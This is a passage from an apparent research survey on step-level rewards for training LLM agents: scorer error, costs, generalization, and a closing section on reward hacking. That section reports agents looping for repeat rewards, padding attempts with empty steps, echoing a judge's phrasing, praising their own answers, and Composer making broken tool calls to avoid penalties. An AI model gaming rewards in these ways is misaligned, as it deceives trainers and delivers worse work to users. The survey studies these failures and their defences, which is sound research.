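| 25 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
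| 100 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 20.0 | 0.28 |

In GRPO, errors in step scores matter when they change how attempts compare with each other. If two attempts have the same length and equally good steps, but only one succeeds and earns an extra point, random errors give the failed attempt the higher total about 24% of the time at 25 steps and 43% at 400. A constant bias doesn't affect this comparison because it adds the same amount to both totals, but it distorts comparisons between attempts of different lengths. With a bias of +0.02 per step, an agent that takes 50 unnecessary steps gains a full point, as much as it would for succeeding.

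These figures assume that errors are independent, which may be too optimistic. If a judge mistakenly treats the duplicates as removed by the warehouse agent, it will probably score many later steps wrongly too. If the errors at any two steps have a correlation of only 0.1, the typical error in the total at 400 steps is about 26 instead of 4.

The figures also depend on the trainer adding up the raw scores. DM-PRM credits each step with only its own score, so errors at other steps don't add to its error. But the average step contributes less in a longer task. If a total progress of 1 is spread evenly over 25 steps, each contributes 0.04, and averaging over 25 similar steps reduces an error of 0.2 to the same size. Over 400 steps, each contributes 0.0025, and reducing the error to that size takes 6,400 similar steps. Real progress is less even, so a few decisive steps may still stand out. Averaging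 also reduces only random errors and doesn't remove bias.

The bound on potentials holds only if there is no discount and a state receives the same number whether it comes at the end of one step or the start of the next. A program that compares files with an answer key can guarantee that the numbers match, but a language model that rates each step separately may not. If the last potential is badly wrong, the total will be too.

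A potential can also measure the wrong thing. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes agents on ALFWorld that earned a potential-based reward for predicting what they would observe next. By the end of every GRPO run, with models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the agents predicted almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks, and their attempts lasted until the step limit.

### Comparing scores with a strong agent's results

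The error of 0.2 is an assumption, and measuring a scorer's real error requires something to compare its scores with. Researchers usually train an agent with the scores and see how well it does. Hernández-Gutiérrez, Merler and colleagues (2026) object in *QVal* that this is expensive and that the result depends on the rest of the training setup as well as the quality of the scores. The inconsistent GRPO baselines in earlier comparisons support that objection.

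QVal tests the scores without training anything. Given a state and several possible actions, it checks whether a method ranks the actions in the same order as the Q-values of a strong reference policy. Each Q-value is the result expected if that policy took over after the action.

The public dataset *signalbench-alfworld*, part of SignalBench (apparently an earlier name for QVal), contains examples of such labels. In one task, the agent has to put a pepper shaker in a drawer and is standing at the cabinet that holds one. Picking up the shaker has a Q-value of 0.857, and then going to a drawer with it has a Q-value of 0.9025. These numbers equal 0.95³ and 0.95², which suggests that the labels discount success by 5% for each remaining step. At the cabinet, a good scorer should rank picking up the shaker above going to a drawer empty-handed, which is one of the alternatives.

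Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues compared 21 methods from seven families in four environments, using six open-weight models and more than 1,200 evaluations. Some used a model's confidence in its own output. Others used self-distillation, in which a model learns from a version of itself, or measured the similarity between numerical representations of texts. Simple prompting consistently beat the recent methods from the literature, and methods from the same family tended to perform alike. The pattern held across model sizes, environments and types of observation.

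This supports using a general-purpose model to score steps, and raises the possibility that some published gains came from the training setup rather than from better scores. But good rankings don't guarantee that the scores will help in training. Xu and colleagues' larger search agent, for example, did worse when trained with scores from untuned judges than when trained with no step scores.

Rankings also can't reveal a constant bias. Adding 0.02 to every score leaves the order of the actions unchanged, so a scorer could rank actions exactly as the reference policy does and still reward needlessly long attempts. Ranking actions within each state doesn't show whether scores are comparable between states, which was the problem with the shopping agent that learned to browse. Training also changes which states the agent visits, and the scorer may be unreliable in new states that a fixed test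 doesn't include.

The reference policy is also an imperfect standard, because a strong agent can recover from mistakes that would make a weaker one fail. Suppose the reference policy succeeds 96% of the time with a check for duplicates and 95% without it, while the agent in training succeeds 40% of the time with the check and 10% without it. The reference Q-values make the check look almost worthless. *Rewarding Progress* found the same weakness in provers that are too capable.

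Some labels also depend on information that the agent doesn't have. In another ALFWorld task, the agent looks for a vase along a row of shelves and finds it on shelf 6. Going to shelf 6 has a Q-value of 0.81, but an agent that hasn't looked yet has no reason to prefer it to shelf 7. The labels may also be optimistic, because they may record the best continuation found instead of the expected result. The visible labels are exact powers of 0.95, and an average over continuations of different lengths usually wouldn't be.

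QVal is hardest to apply to the longest tasks. The lowest label among the visible ALFWorld examples, 0.158, corresponds to 36 remaining steps. On a task with thousands of steps, there may be no reference agent that succeeds often enough to produce useful Q-values, and estimating them by running repeated continuations would take a great deal of compute.

Another option is to compare progress scores with final success, which requires no stronger agent. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) compared three scores this way, using attempts by partially trained web agents on tasks held out from training. One score rewarded visible activity, such as clicks and edits to forms. Another came from a language model that judged partial completion from what appeared on the page. The third, based on checks of the website's underlying data, predicted success substantially better than the other two.

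Simple prompting may therefore be a strong choice when nobody can check the hidden state, but a weaker one when a program can. The web study also measured the share of attempts that fail despite a progress score above 0.8, which would be useful to track on longer tasks. If that share rises with task length, high scores are less trustworthy on longer tasks.

### When the scorer has too much to read

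Errors in step scores may also grow as an attempt goes on, because the scorer has more to read. Each web search or program run can add pages of text, and the fact needed to judge a step may be far back in the log.

A long task doesn't always require a long input. Chen and colleagues distinguish a task's horizon from a model's context length, the amount of text the model can process at once. Software can keep a long task within a short context by summarizing what has happened so far.

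*PRInTS* (Lee, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a 4-billion-parameter process reward model for agents that search for information. The model keeps a running summary of the attempt, which it updates at each step using the question, the previous summary, the latest tool output and the agent's new step. To score a possible next step, it reads the summary and the latest output instead of the full history, so its input stays short.

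The score estimates information gain, which here means the change in the agent's chance of reaching the right answer. To create the training labels, the team ran M continuations before and after a step and calculated

g = (share correct after the step − share correct before it) × M/2

With eight continuations, a step that raises the number of correct answers from two to five gets a score of 1.5. The model learns to predict this score and to rank the better of two steps higher. Pairs with nearly equal scores get less weight because the difference may be noise.

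Lee and colleagues used the model to choose among four possible next steps at each point, without changing the agent. They used GPT-5 to judge the answers and averaged accuracy over three runs.

| Agent | Without PRInTS | With PRInTS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.5% | 38.8% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, 30 billion parameters | 62.9% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, on one benchmark | 40.0% | 44.0% |

A scorer that they trained on the same data to give only good-or-bad verdicts raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by just 1.5 points.

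They also varied how much of the attempt the scorer could read. This comparison used three of the seven test sets, on which Qwen3-32B averaged 36.0% without a scorer.

| What the scorer read | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Latest step | 42.2% |
| Latest two steps | 44.1% |
| Latest four steps | 39.9% |
| Full history | 39.5% |
| Running summary | 47.2% |

Reading more history made the scorer less useful, even though the full history contains everything in the shorter versions. This is direct evidence that a growing log can reduce the value of step scores. However, some of the gap may be due to the unfamiliar format of raw histories if the scorer had learned from summaries. On one of the three test sets, the latest two steps also gave a better result than the summary (61.0% versus 58.7%).

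A running summary can also make errors persist. If it records that the warehouse agent has cleaned the customer records but omits the remaining duplicates, later scores will be too high until the omission is corrected. Correlated errors like these add up fastest. The scorer may need to reread the original files occasionally, or a program may need to check the most important facts in the summary.

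Giving PRInTS more candidate steps to choose from helped only up to a point. On one test set, the gain grew from 2.5 points with two candidates to 8.9 points with eight, then shrank with 16. The scorer undervalued finishing, as did the one for the shopping agent that stopped buying. With 16 candidates, one usually seemed likely to yield more information, and the scorer chose it over a step that gave the correct answer. The agent then kept searching until it ran out of steps.

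Lee and colleagues did not use PRInTS as a training reward, citing the computation required. Their results therefore show that a summary can help a scorer choose good steps, but they don't show whether its scores stay reliable while an agent trains on them.

### The lengths tested so far

Most of the evidence for step scores comes from short tasks. *Beyond Timestamps* (2026) trains agents under the same limits for ALFWorld and WebShop as the DM-PRM tests, and allows only four turns for search questions.

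Attempts in TEV-Gym are longer, averaging 14.8 minutes in the timings by Hu and colleagues. Even at this length, their trained 27-billion-parameter model often ran out of context. In one group of eight attempts at the warehouse repair, five ended because they filled the 65,000-token context.

Researchers already evaluate agents on much longer tasks. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench has 46 command-line tasks, including software projects and the reproduction of experiments, and gives partial credit. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the average run takes 88.9 minutes and 239 "episodes", which appear to be turns. Grok 4.5, the strongest model tested, earned at least 95% of the credit on only 28.3% of the tasks. A much smaller open model would probably fail nearly all of them, so intermediate rewards should be most useful on tasks like these.

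The evaluation organization METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks and left few failures from which to estimate an upper limit. In May, Claude Mythos Preview completed some tasks that would take a person roughly 16 hours, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

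| Task or estimate | Length | Agents trained on it with intermediate rewards? |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Up to 15 turns | Yes |
| ALFWorld | Up to 50 turns | Yes |
| TEV-Gym | 14.8 minutes of agent time on average | Yes |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | 239 episodes and 88.9 minutes of agent time on average | No, evaluation only |
| METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours of human work | No, evaluation only |

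The last row gives human time, while the others give agent time, and an agent may need far less or far more time than a person. The gap between 14.8 minutes and 12 hours therefore doesn't mean that METR's tasks are about 50 times as long. In agent time, runs on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench last six times as long as those in TEV-Gym.

Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI barely rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, but it rose steadily beyond that. A tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours therefore adds much more difficulty than one from 3 minutes to 30. An experiment limited to tasks of 2 to 30 minutes could find that step scores stay accurate only because the tasks barely got harder.

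METR's estimates may also overstate what agents can do at work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research tasks, which are messier than benchmark tasks. If he is right, agents start to need help on shorter tasks than METR's figures suggest.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) updated the measurements in November. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review. In one test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In another, they designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. A general-purpose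 model that scored each step of a research project would need similar judgment, and there might be no reliable final result to reveal its mistakes.

No published training run appears to use step scores on tasks lasting many hours, though AI laboratories may have done such training privately. Public results show that step scores can help over tens of turns and that computed progress can help on tasks of about 15 minutes, but the evidence doesn't extend much further.

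### An experiment that could settle the question

TEV-Gym would suit a direct test because its programs can lengthen a task and compute true progress. A good experiment would add stages to produce versions of the same kind of task with about 25, 100, 400 and 1,600 dependent steps. The longer versions would need easier steps, so that agents started with similar success rates on all of them. Otherwise, agents would fail more often on longer tasks, and the experiment couldn't separate the effect of failure from the effect of length.

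Researchers could do part of the experiment without any training by asking a general-purpose model to score recorded attempts and comparing its scores with the true changes in potential. This would show how large the model's errors are, whether they are biased or correlated, and whether they grow later in an attempt. Repeating the test with full histories and with running summaries would show how much of the error comes from the amount of text the model has to read.

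For the training part, separate agents would learn from each of the following:

- The final outcome alone, with groups as large as the computing budget allows.
- The outcome and the computed potential.
- The outcome and the model's step scores.
- The outcome and the same step scores, shuffled among the steps.

Each agent would get the same total amount of computation, including the computation used for scoring, and each setting would need several runs. The main result would be how often the agents passed the strict verifier on new tasks.

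If the model's step scores stopped beating outcome training as tasks got longer but the computed potential still beat it, the likely cause would be inaccurate scoring. If neither beat it on longer tasks, better scores alone probably wouldn't help, and the problem would be how the trainer uses them or what the agent can learn. If both still beat outcome training at 1,600 steps, there would be much less reason to worry about accumulating errors, at least for tasks whose progress a program can check.

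## Supplying rewards for thousands of tasks of many types

A scorer that stays accurate on long tasks is of limited use if someone has to rebuild it for every task, because developers train agents on thousands of tasks and keep adding new types. An approach may work well for many tasks of one type but badly for new types. TEV-Gym's warehouse program, for example, can generate any number of repair tasks with their milestones included, but it can't score an expense report.

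### Three separate costs

Some work, such as writing a milestone detector, is done once per environment, while work such as writing a rubric must be repeated for every task instance. Every rollout also requires computation, and a trainer may run dozens of rollouts per task. The table shows the additional work and computation each approach requires in an environment that already has tasks and a final grader.

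| Approach | Work per environment | Work per task instance | Computation per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward alone | None | None | None, but hard tasks need more rollouts |
| Step credit from final results (GiGPO, HCAPO, TRACE, Self-Credit, GACA) | Little, though GiGPO and GACA need states that recur | None, except that TRACE needs an answer in words | From almost nothing to an extra model pass |
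| Hand-written milestones (BEACON) | A detector | A list of milestones, unless tasks share one | Almost none |
| Subgoals written by a model (MiRA) | Example tasks and instructions | One request to a large model | Checks by a large model and a trained critic |
| Generated milestones (TEV-Gym) | A generator program and its tests | About 30 seconds of computing | Comparing files with the answer |
| Reward code written by a model (Eureka, Reward Design Agent) | Access to the simulator's measurements | Several full training runs | Almost none |
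| PRM trained on human labels | New labels, if the old scorer doesn't transfer | None | A scorer pass per step |
| PRM trained on repeated attempts | A way to return to earlier states, and new labels | Many extra rollouts for each task labeled | A scorer pass per step |
| PRM trained on ordinary attempts (both AgentPRMs, OPRL) | Retraining | None | A scorer pass per step |
| Rubric and judge model | Little | A rubric | A judge reads the whole attempt |
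| Rules written by a model (TRCA) | Fifteen rules and a parser | None | Almost none |
| General-purpose model scoring steps (DM-PRM) | A question and settings | None | Judge requests covering every step |
| Agent scoring itself (Self-Guide, MISE) | Instructions and a training schedule | None | Extra text from the agent |

Most of the cost of process reward models comes from labeling steps. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), an overview of the field, says the central challenge for these models is getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation.

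Whether a cost belongs in the first or second column also depends on the type of work. According to Barber and Denain, a clone of a spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains just one. When there is only one task, a detector that works only in that code repository is effectively a cost per task.

### What milestones would add to the bill

In early 2026, several of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a training task at $200 to $2,000. Especially complex software tasks rarely cost as much as $20,000. Simple replicas of websites cost about $20,000 each, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like Slack. Exclusive use cost four to five times as much. The article gives no separate price for partial scores, so their cost has to be estimated.

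Suppose an expert who charges $100 an hour writes eight milestones for each task and spends 15 minutes on each milestone. That takes two hours and costs $200 per task. For 10,000 tasks, the total is $2 million and 20,000 hours, or about ten people working full time for a year.

This would double the price of the cheapest tasks and raise the price of a $2,000 task by 10%. But computation is the larger expense. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, an environment company, that developers spend about $2,400 on computation per task during training, or $24 million for 10,000 tasks. Developers would recover the price of the milestones if these cut spending on computation by a little over 8%. TEV-Gym's progress reward cut the computing time per training step by 46% in one experiment, although hand-written milestones might save less.

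Money is therefore probably not the main obstacle for a large laboratory. One founder said finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and checking the quality of their work was hard. A researcher worried that contractors would have a language model do the job. Milestones multiply the number of things to check. If 5% of them are wrong and the errors are independent, about 34% of tasks with eight milestones will contain at least one error. Having a second person spend five minutes checking each milestone would add about $670,000 to the budget.

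A generator avoids most of this work when there are many tasks of each kind. If writing and testing a generator takes 100 hours, or $10,000, it costs less than hand-written milestones once it produces more than 50 tasks. For 10,000 tasks, hand-written milestones would cost $2 million, while generators would cost $200,000 if there were 20 kinds of task and $10 million if there were 1,000.

Some collections are that varied. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, draws on 10,000 tool-use tasks spread over 1,000 synthetic environments, an average of ten each. It uses only a program that checks the final state of each task, without step scores or a judge model. *Rufus-Air* reports gains in general tool use but no comparison with intermediate rewards. The choice is understandable with so few tasks per environment, because each detector or generator would be used so little.

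A general-purpose judge, by contrast, needs little preparation but costs money on every rollout. With 64 rollouts of each of 10,000 tasks, a judge adds $6,400 at one cent per rollout and $640,000 at one dollar.

### Whether trained scorers work on new tasks

A trained process reward model that worked on tasks it had never seen would save money, because the trainer could pay for its labels once. The first careful tests, in mathematics, were discouraging. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to mathematical olympiads. Experts marked the first wrong step in each solution or confirmed that it had none, and the scorers being tested had to do the same.

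In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) then used the benchmark to compare sources of training labels. Each score below is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on flawless ones, so a scorer that approves everything gets 0. Omni-MATH is the hardest of the four problem sets.

| Scorer | Grade-school problems | Omni-MATH | Average of four sets |
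|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B, a published PRM | 70.8 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| PRM with labels from repeated attempts | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| PRM with labels from a judge model | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| PRM with human labels | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| PRM with labels on which repeated attempts and the judge agreed | 82.4 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted, majority of eight answers | 76.2 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
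| o1-mini, prompted | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

Every scorer did worse on harder problems, but those trained on labels from repeated attempts declined the most. Skywork's decline is somewhat exaggerated because Zheng and colleagues chose its cutoff for a "correct" step using the grade-school problems. The comparison between labels from repeated attempts and labels from the judge is cleaner because both sets covered the same 860,000 solutions.

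This is likely because a correct answer is weaker evidence that the steps are correct when the problem is hard. Among solutions with correct answers, experts found a faulty step in 3.5% for grade-school problems and 51.8% for Omni-MATH problems. Labels based on whether continuations succeed will often mark such steps as correct. These labels also depend on which model wrote the continuations, so they may not suit steps written by another model.

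Zhang and colleagues improved the labels by keeping only solutions where the repeated attempts and the judge model located the first error in the same place. In their initial test, this discarded about 60% of the data, yet the resulting scorer did much better than one trained on all the labels from repeated attempts. Their final 7-billion-parameter PRM also beat Qwen2.5-72B, the much larger model used as the judge. Poor transfer is therefore partly due to bad labels, which trainers can fix.

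Human labels don't fully solve the problem either. The annotators for ProcessBench had doctoral-level training in mathematics and could see a reference solution, but they still disagreed so often that the team discarded about 30% of the solutions.

These tests changed the difficulty of the problems but not the subject. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger change, using agent tasks. Each of its 984 test cases, drawn from four tool-use benchmarks, offers a correct action and a plausible wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. Many PRMs trained on mathematics or web browsing, along with many open general-purpose models, struggled to exceed 55%, which largely confirms the earlier warning.

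PRMs trained on tool use did much better, but how well they transferred to new data depended on the training method. Two that learned by imitating labeled examples scored 20.4% and 13.6% lower, in relative terms, on data unlike their training data. A third, trained by reinforcement learning to pick the correct action, improved on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Commercial models also did well without special training, though the test may favor them. Li and colleagues used GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Gemini model to decide which test cases to keep, then tested GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a different Gemini model on those cases.

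### One judge for web, desktop and phone tasks

In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the most direct effort to build a single reward for many kinds of software. They trained a 9-billion-parameter judge on attempts at 10,905 tasks in 1,473 applications on the web, Windows, macOS, Ubuntu and Android. Larger models produced most of the labels, guided by about 20 attempts that a person had scored.

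The judge first turns the screenshots and clicks into a written timeline. It then looks for the evidence it needs, asking focused questions about one screenshot at a time, for up to eight rounds. At the end it rates the whole attempt on seven scales, such as completion and wasted effort, and puts every step into one of nine classes. A small separate model converts the ratings into an attempt score, S. Each class has a fixed value: +0.15 for completing a subgoal, −0.15 for a harmful action, −0.05 for a detour and 0 for routine work. The reward for the attempt is

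R = S + 2 × (average value of its steps)

Suppose an attempt has S = 0.3 and ten steps, of which two complete subgoals, one is harmful and seven are routine. The step values average 0.015, so R is 0.33. Averaging keeps an agent from raising its reward just by taking more steps, but every step in the attempt still gets the same credit.

The judge covers many applications, but the training experiments covered only three parts of OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks: the Chrome browser, the presentation program Impress and the operating system. Wan and colleagues trained a separate agent for each part, on 12 to 24 tasks with at most 15 steps per attempt. Averaged across two base models, agents trained with rewards from SeekJudge solved 29.8% of the test tasks, while those trained with rewards from OSWorld's own checking programs solved 26.5%. The gap of 3.3 points is almost three times its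 standard error, and it is more impressive because the checking programs also graded the test.

Whether the step scores contributed is much less clear. The team tested them separately with one base model on Impress:

| Reward | Test success on Impress |
|---|---|
| OSWorld's checking programs | 30.4% |
| SeekJudge, pass or fail | 35.9% |
| SeekJudge, graded score for the attempt | 33.6% |
| Graded score plus the average step value | 38.8% |
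| Graded score, average step value and separate credit for each step | 40.3% |

Adding the average step value to the graded score gained 5.2 points. Repeated runs had a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.8, and the gain is suggestive at best. The gain over SeekJudge's pass-or-fail verdict was only 2.9 points, about what noise alone could produce.

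Separate credit for each step looks best in this table but did not reliably help elsewhere. Across the six combinations of base model and application, its effect on success ranged from −10.0 to +10.3 points and averaged about −1.6. Inaccurate step labels may explain this. On a human-labeled test set covering 177 applications, the judge found only 33% of the wrong steps, and only 45% of the steps it marked as wrong were actually wrong. It was much better at judging whole attempts, scoring 74.2 on a measure where an independent human expert scored 82.2.

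Setting up SeekJudge in a new environment also took some work. To convert its ratings into rewards, the team used about 1,000 attempts from the three OSWorld domains, labeled by the same checking programs that the judge was meant to replace. With a conversion made without those attempts, success on Impress was 36.5%, so most of the advantage remained. The evidence therefore supports using one general judge for finished attempts across similar software more than it supports using one for individual steps.

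### What counts as progress in open-ended work

Judges also need a definition of progress that applies to every task. In the warehouse repair, progress is easy to define because each correct table brings the files closer to a known answer. In research, an agent may spend a day on an idea, find that it doesn't work and delete the code. Nothing from that day appears in the final result, but trying the idea may have been the right decision.

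Suppose an agent must explain why a model trains slowly. There are four equally likely causes, and it has time to test one before giving its answer. If it guesses immediately, it has a 25% chance of being right. If it tests a cause first, it has a 25% chance of finding the answer directly, and otherwise a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly among the other three. That gives it a 50% chance overall. Now suppose the test rules out the cause that the agent picked, which leaves a 33% chance. Three reasonable definitions of progress give this step different scores:

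| What the scorer measures | Score |
|---|---|
| Progress visible in the output files | 0 |
| Change in the chance of success once the result is known | −17 points |
| Advantage of testing over guessing immediately | +25 points |

When the warehouse agent loads a correct table, the three measures will usually agree. In research, they can disagree about even an ordinary step, such as a well-chosen experiment with a negative result. The last measure is the most sensible basis for a reward, but it requires knowing how the research could have gone if the agent had acted differently.

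Current judges have trouble with milder versions of this problem. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a set of human-labeled steps from agents that use tools, has a neutral label for harmless exploration that doesn't advance the task. Language models often confused such steps with errors and were too generous overall. SeekJudge's instructions define a detour as a step that an ideal agent who knew the correct approach wouldn't have taken. That test works for changing a slide's font, but in open-ended research nobody knows the correct approach yet. Even for household chores and shopping, DM-PRM needed different questions, weights and bases of comparison.

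The wider literature suggests the same limit. The survey *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that step rewards helped less in language tasks such as creative writing than in logical ones such as coding. It also describes an asymmetry between making tasks and checking them. Good new mathematics problems are hard to write but their answers are easy to check, while anyone can propose a writing or healthcare task that takes an expert to grade. Tasks that need expert grading may therefore be easy to produce in large numbers, but rewards for them are still hard to supply, whether for steps or for the final result.

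### Milestones or more tasks

A trainer may not need rewards for every kind of task if skills carry over from one kind to another. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) reports on an agent trained on customer-support work in a single simulated company. The agent's success rate on Toolathlon, a set of 108 tasks in 32 applications, rose from 18.8% to 25.6%, or about seven more tasks. Toolathlon includes managing cloud software and grading coursework, which have little to do with customer support. If such transfer is common, excellent rewards for a few dozen kinds of task could be more useful than mediocre rewards for thousands.

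The fairest test would compare ways of spending the same budget. At the prices above, and with $2,400 of computation per task, the $2 million for milestones on 10,000 tasks could instead buy about 450 to 770 more tasks with only a final grader. That is a small increase, so milestones wouldn't need to help much to be the better purchase. Using a judge model would leave most of the money for more tasks or rollouts.

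Researchers could give each of these options the same budget, train an agent with each and count the tasks it completes. They should keep some kinds of task out of both training and the design of the rewards. On half of these, they would test each agent without further training to measure how well its skills transfer. On the other half, they would continue training with the existing scorer, without new labels, instructions or settings, and train a matching agent on the final outcome alone. If the scorer still helped there, it could cover new kinds of task with little extra work. If it helped only after people had adjusted it, the hours they spent would show how much work each new kind requires. For open-ended research, experts would have to compare the finished work without knowing which reward each agent had trained on.

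## How intermediate rewards are gamed, and the defences

A scorer that judges recorded attempts well can still fail once an agent trains on its scores. Training makes whatever scores well more common, so it also finds cases where poor work gets a high score. Researchers disagree about whether intermediate rewards make this problem worse. Some argue that each extra reward gives the agent something else to exploit, which was among DeepSeek's reasons for giving up on process reward models. Others reply that the incentive to cheat is strongest when honest work gets no reward, as on tasks the agent almost never completes.

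### Collecting the same reward again

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score points by hitting targets along the course, but earn none directly for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there, hitting them repeatedly, while catching fire and crashing into other boats. It scored 20% more on average than human players, even though it didn't finish the race.

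Google DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it wasn't based on a potential. The 1998 bicycle agent exploited the same flaw.

### Padding an attempt with empty steps

If every new step earns reward, an agent can collect it without looping, simply by adding useless steps. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. They rewarded right answers and added a process reward model's score for every step. The model learned to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem. On one number puzzle, it began with steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and ended with steps that contained a single word or an emoji. Its total reward reached 146.42, although a right answer was worth only 5.

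The scorer gave the emptiest steps only 0.12 to 0.20, but with no limit on the number of steps, the model could still raise its total reward by adding more of them. Accuracy fell from 24.9% before training to 11.2% after one pass through the data, while a model rewarded only for right answers reached 30.6%. The simple rule tested against DM-PRM failed in a similar way, because it rewarded agents for looking around and checking their inventory.

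### Writing for the judge

When a language model judges an agent's work, the agent can learn to produce whatever the judge scores highly. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports a case involving a model trained to simulate software environments for agents by predicting what the software would return after each action. The model learned to insert reassurances such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions, because both raised its rubric scores.

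*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) found the same behavior in agents that revise themselves in response to a judge's scores. One agent that identified defects raised its score by adopting the judge's phrasing, although its precision didn't change. The judge's exact agreement with human labels also fell from 80% on the 15 directories used to tune it to 51.9% on the full set of 54 code repositories.

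In ordinary training, it is hard to tell how much of a rising score is real improvement. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) solved this by adding a known bias to the reward. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the sum of a normal judge's score and a 0.5 bonus for a feature such as praising its own answer. They tried four biases on two sets of tasks, and in six of the eight combinations the total kept rising while the normal score stalled or fell. Hacking began between step 68 and step 478. On a test of health advice, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

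The bias took hold sooner when good answers early in training often had the favored feature. A bias toward a plausible feature is therefore more dangerous than a bias toward an absurd one, because rewarding good answers also reinforces the plausible feature.

### Settling for partial credit

An agent can also do the safe part of a job and stop. Cursor, a company that makes coding software, based part of the reward for its coding agent, Composer, on the edits the agent made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. It also learned to make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor had been discarding attempts with broken calls, so Composer avoided a penalty this way until the company began counting those attempts as bad examples.

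The scoring formula of the WebShop simulation shows how much an agent can earn this way. *VH-GPO* (2026) gives it as

score = product-type match × (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if the price is right) / (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

Suppose a user asks for a product with two attributes and two options, such as a size and a color. An agent that buys the right type of product at the right price, with both attributes but neither option, scores (2 + 0 + 1)/5 = 0.6, even though the user would have to return the order. *VH-GPO* therefore uses this score only for evaluation and rewards only perfect purchases during training.

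Partial credit sometimes works better than an all-or-nothing reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studied outputs that had to satisfy two constraints. When the model started out much better at one, giving half the reward for each could either slow the learning of both or lead to fast learning where the all-or-nothing reward failed. When the model satisfied the two about equally often at the start, either reward tended to work.

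### Limiting what extra steps can earn

If the boat had earned points only for changes in its position along the course, as in potential-based shaping, a full circle would have earned nothing. *ProCredit* (2026) applies this to language agents by running a task's acceptance checks on intermediate states and crediting the change in the result, so the checks must give sensible results on unfinished work. An agent can still stop early and keep what it has earned, unless the trainer resets the potential at the end, as the shaping theorem requires.

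Gao and colleagues also used differences to stop padding, but subtracted in the other direction. In their Delta method, each step's reward is its own score minus the next step's score. The exceptions are the next-to-last step, which keeps its full score, and the last, which gets only the reward for a right answer. If the first three of four steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their rewards are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. These rewards always add up to the first step's score, however many steps follow. From any later step onward, they add up to that step's score, so the agent still learns which steps the scorer rated highly.

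Their other method, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and removes anything positive:

r = min(score − η, 0)

One defence is to give most steps 0 and deduct points for poor ones, so an agent can't raise its reward by adding unnecessary steps. But an excellent step then earns no more than an adequate one, and an agent can avoid every deduction by doing very little.

| Reward for the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Accuracy on MATH |
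|---|---|
| Right answers only | 30.6% |
| Right answers and summed step scores, after one pass | 11.2% |
| Right answers and Clip | 30.3% |
| Right answers and Delta | 30.7% |
| Right answers, Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

The defences prevented the collapse. With them in place, adding step scores improved results by less than a point over rewarding right answers alone.

### Taking the lowest score instead of the sum

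*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) attributes the hacking of process reward models mainly to crediting each step with the sum of its own score and all later scores. The paper's method, PURE, judges an attempt by its worst step. That step and every step before it receive the lowest score as credit, and later steps receive 0. The table applies both rules to one warehouse attempt, using invented scores and showing the credit before the trainer subtracts a baseline.

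| Step | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
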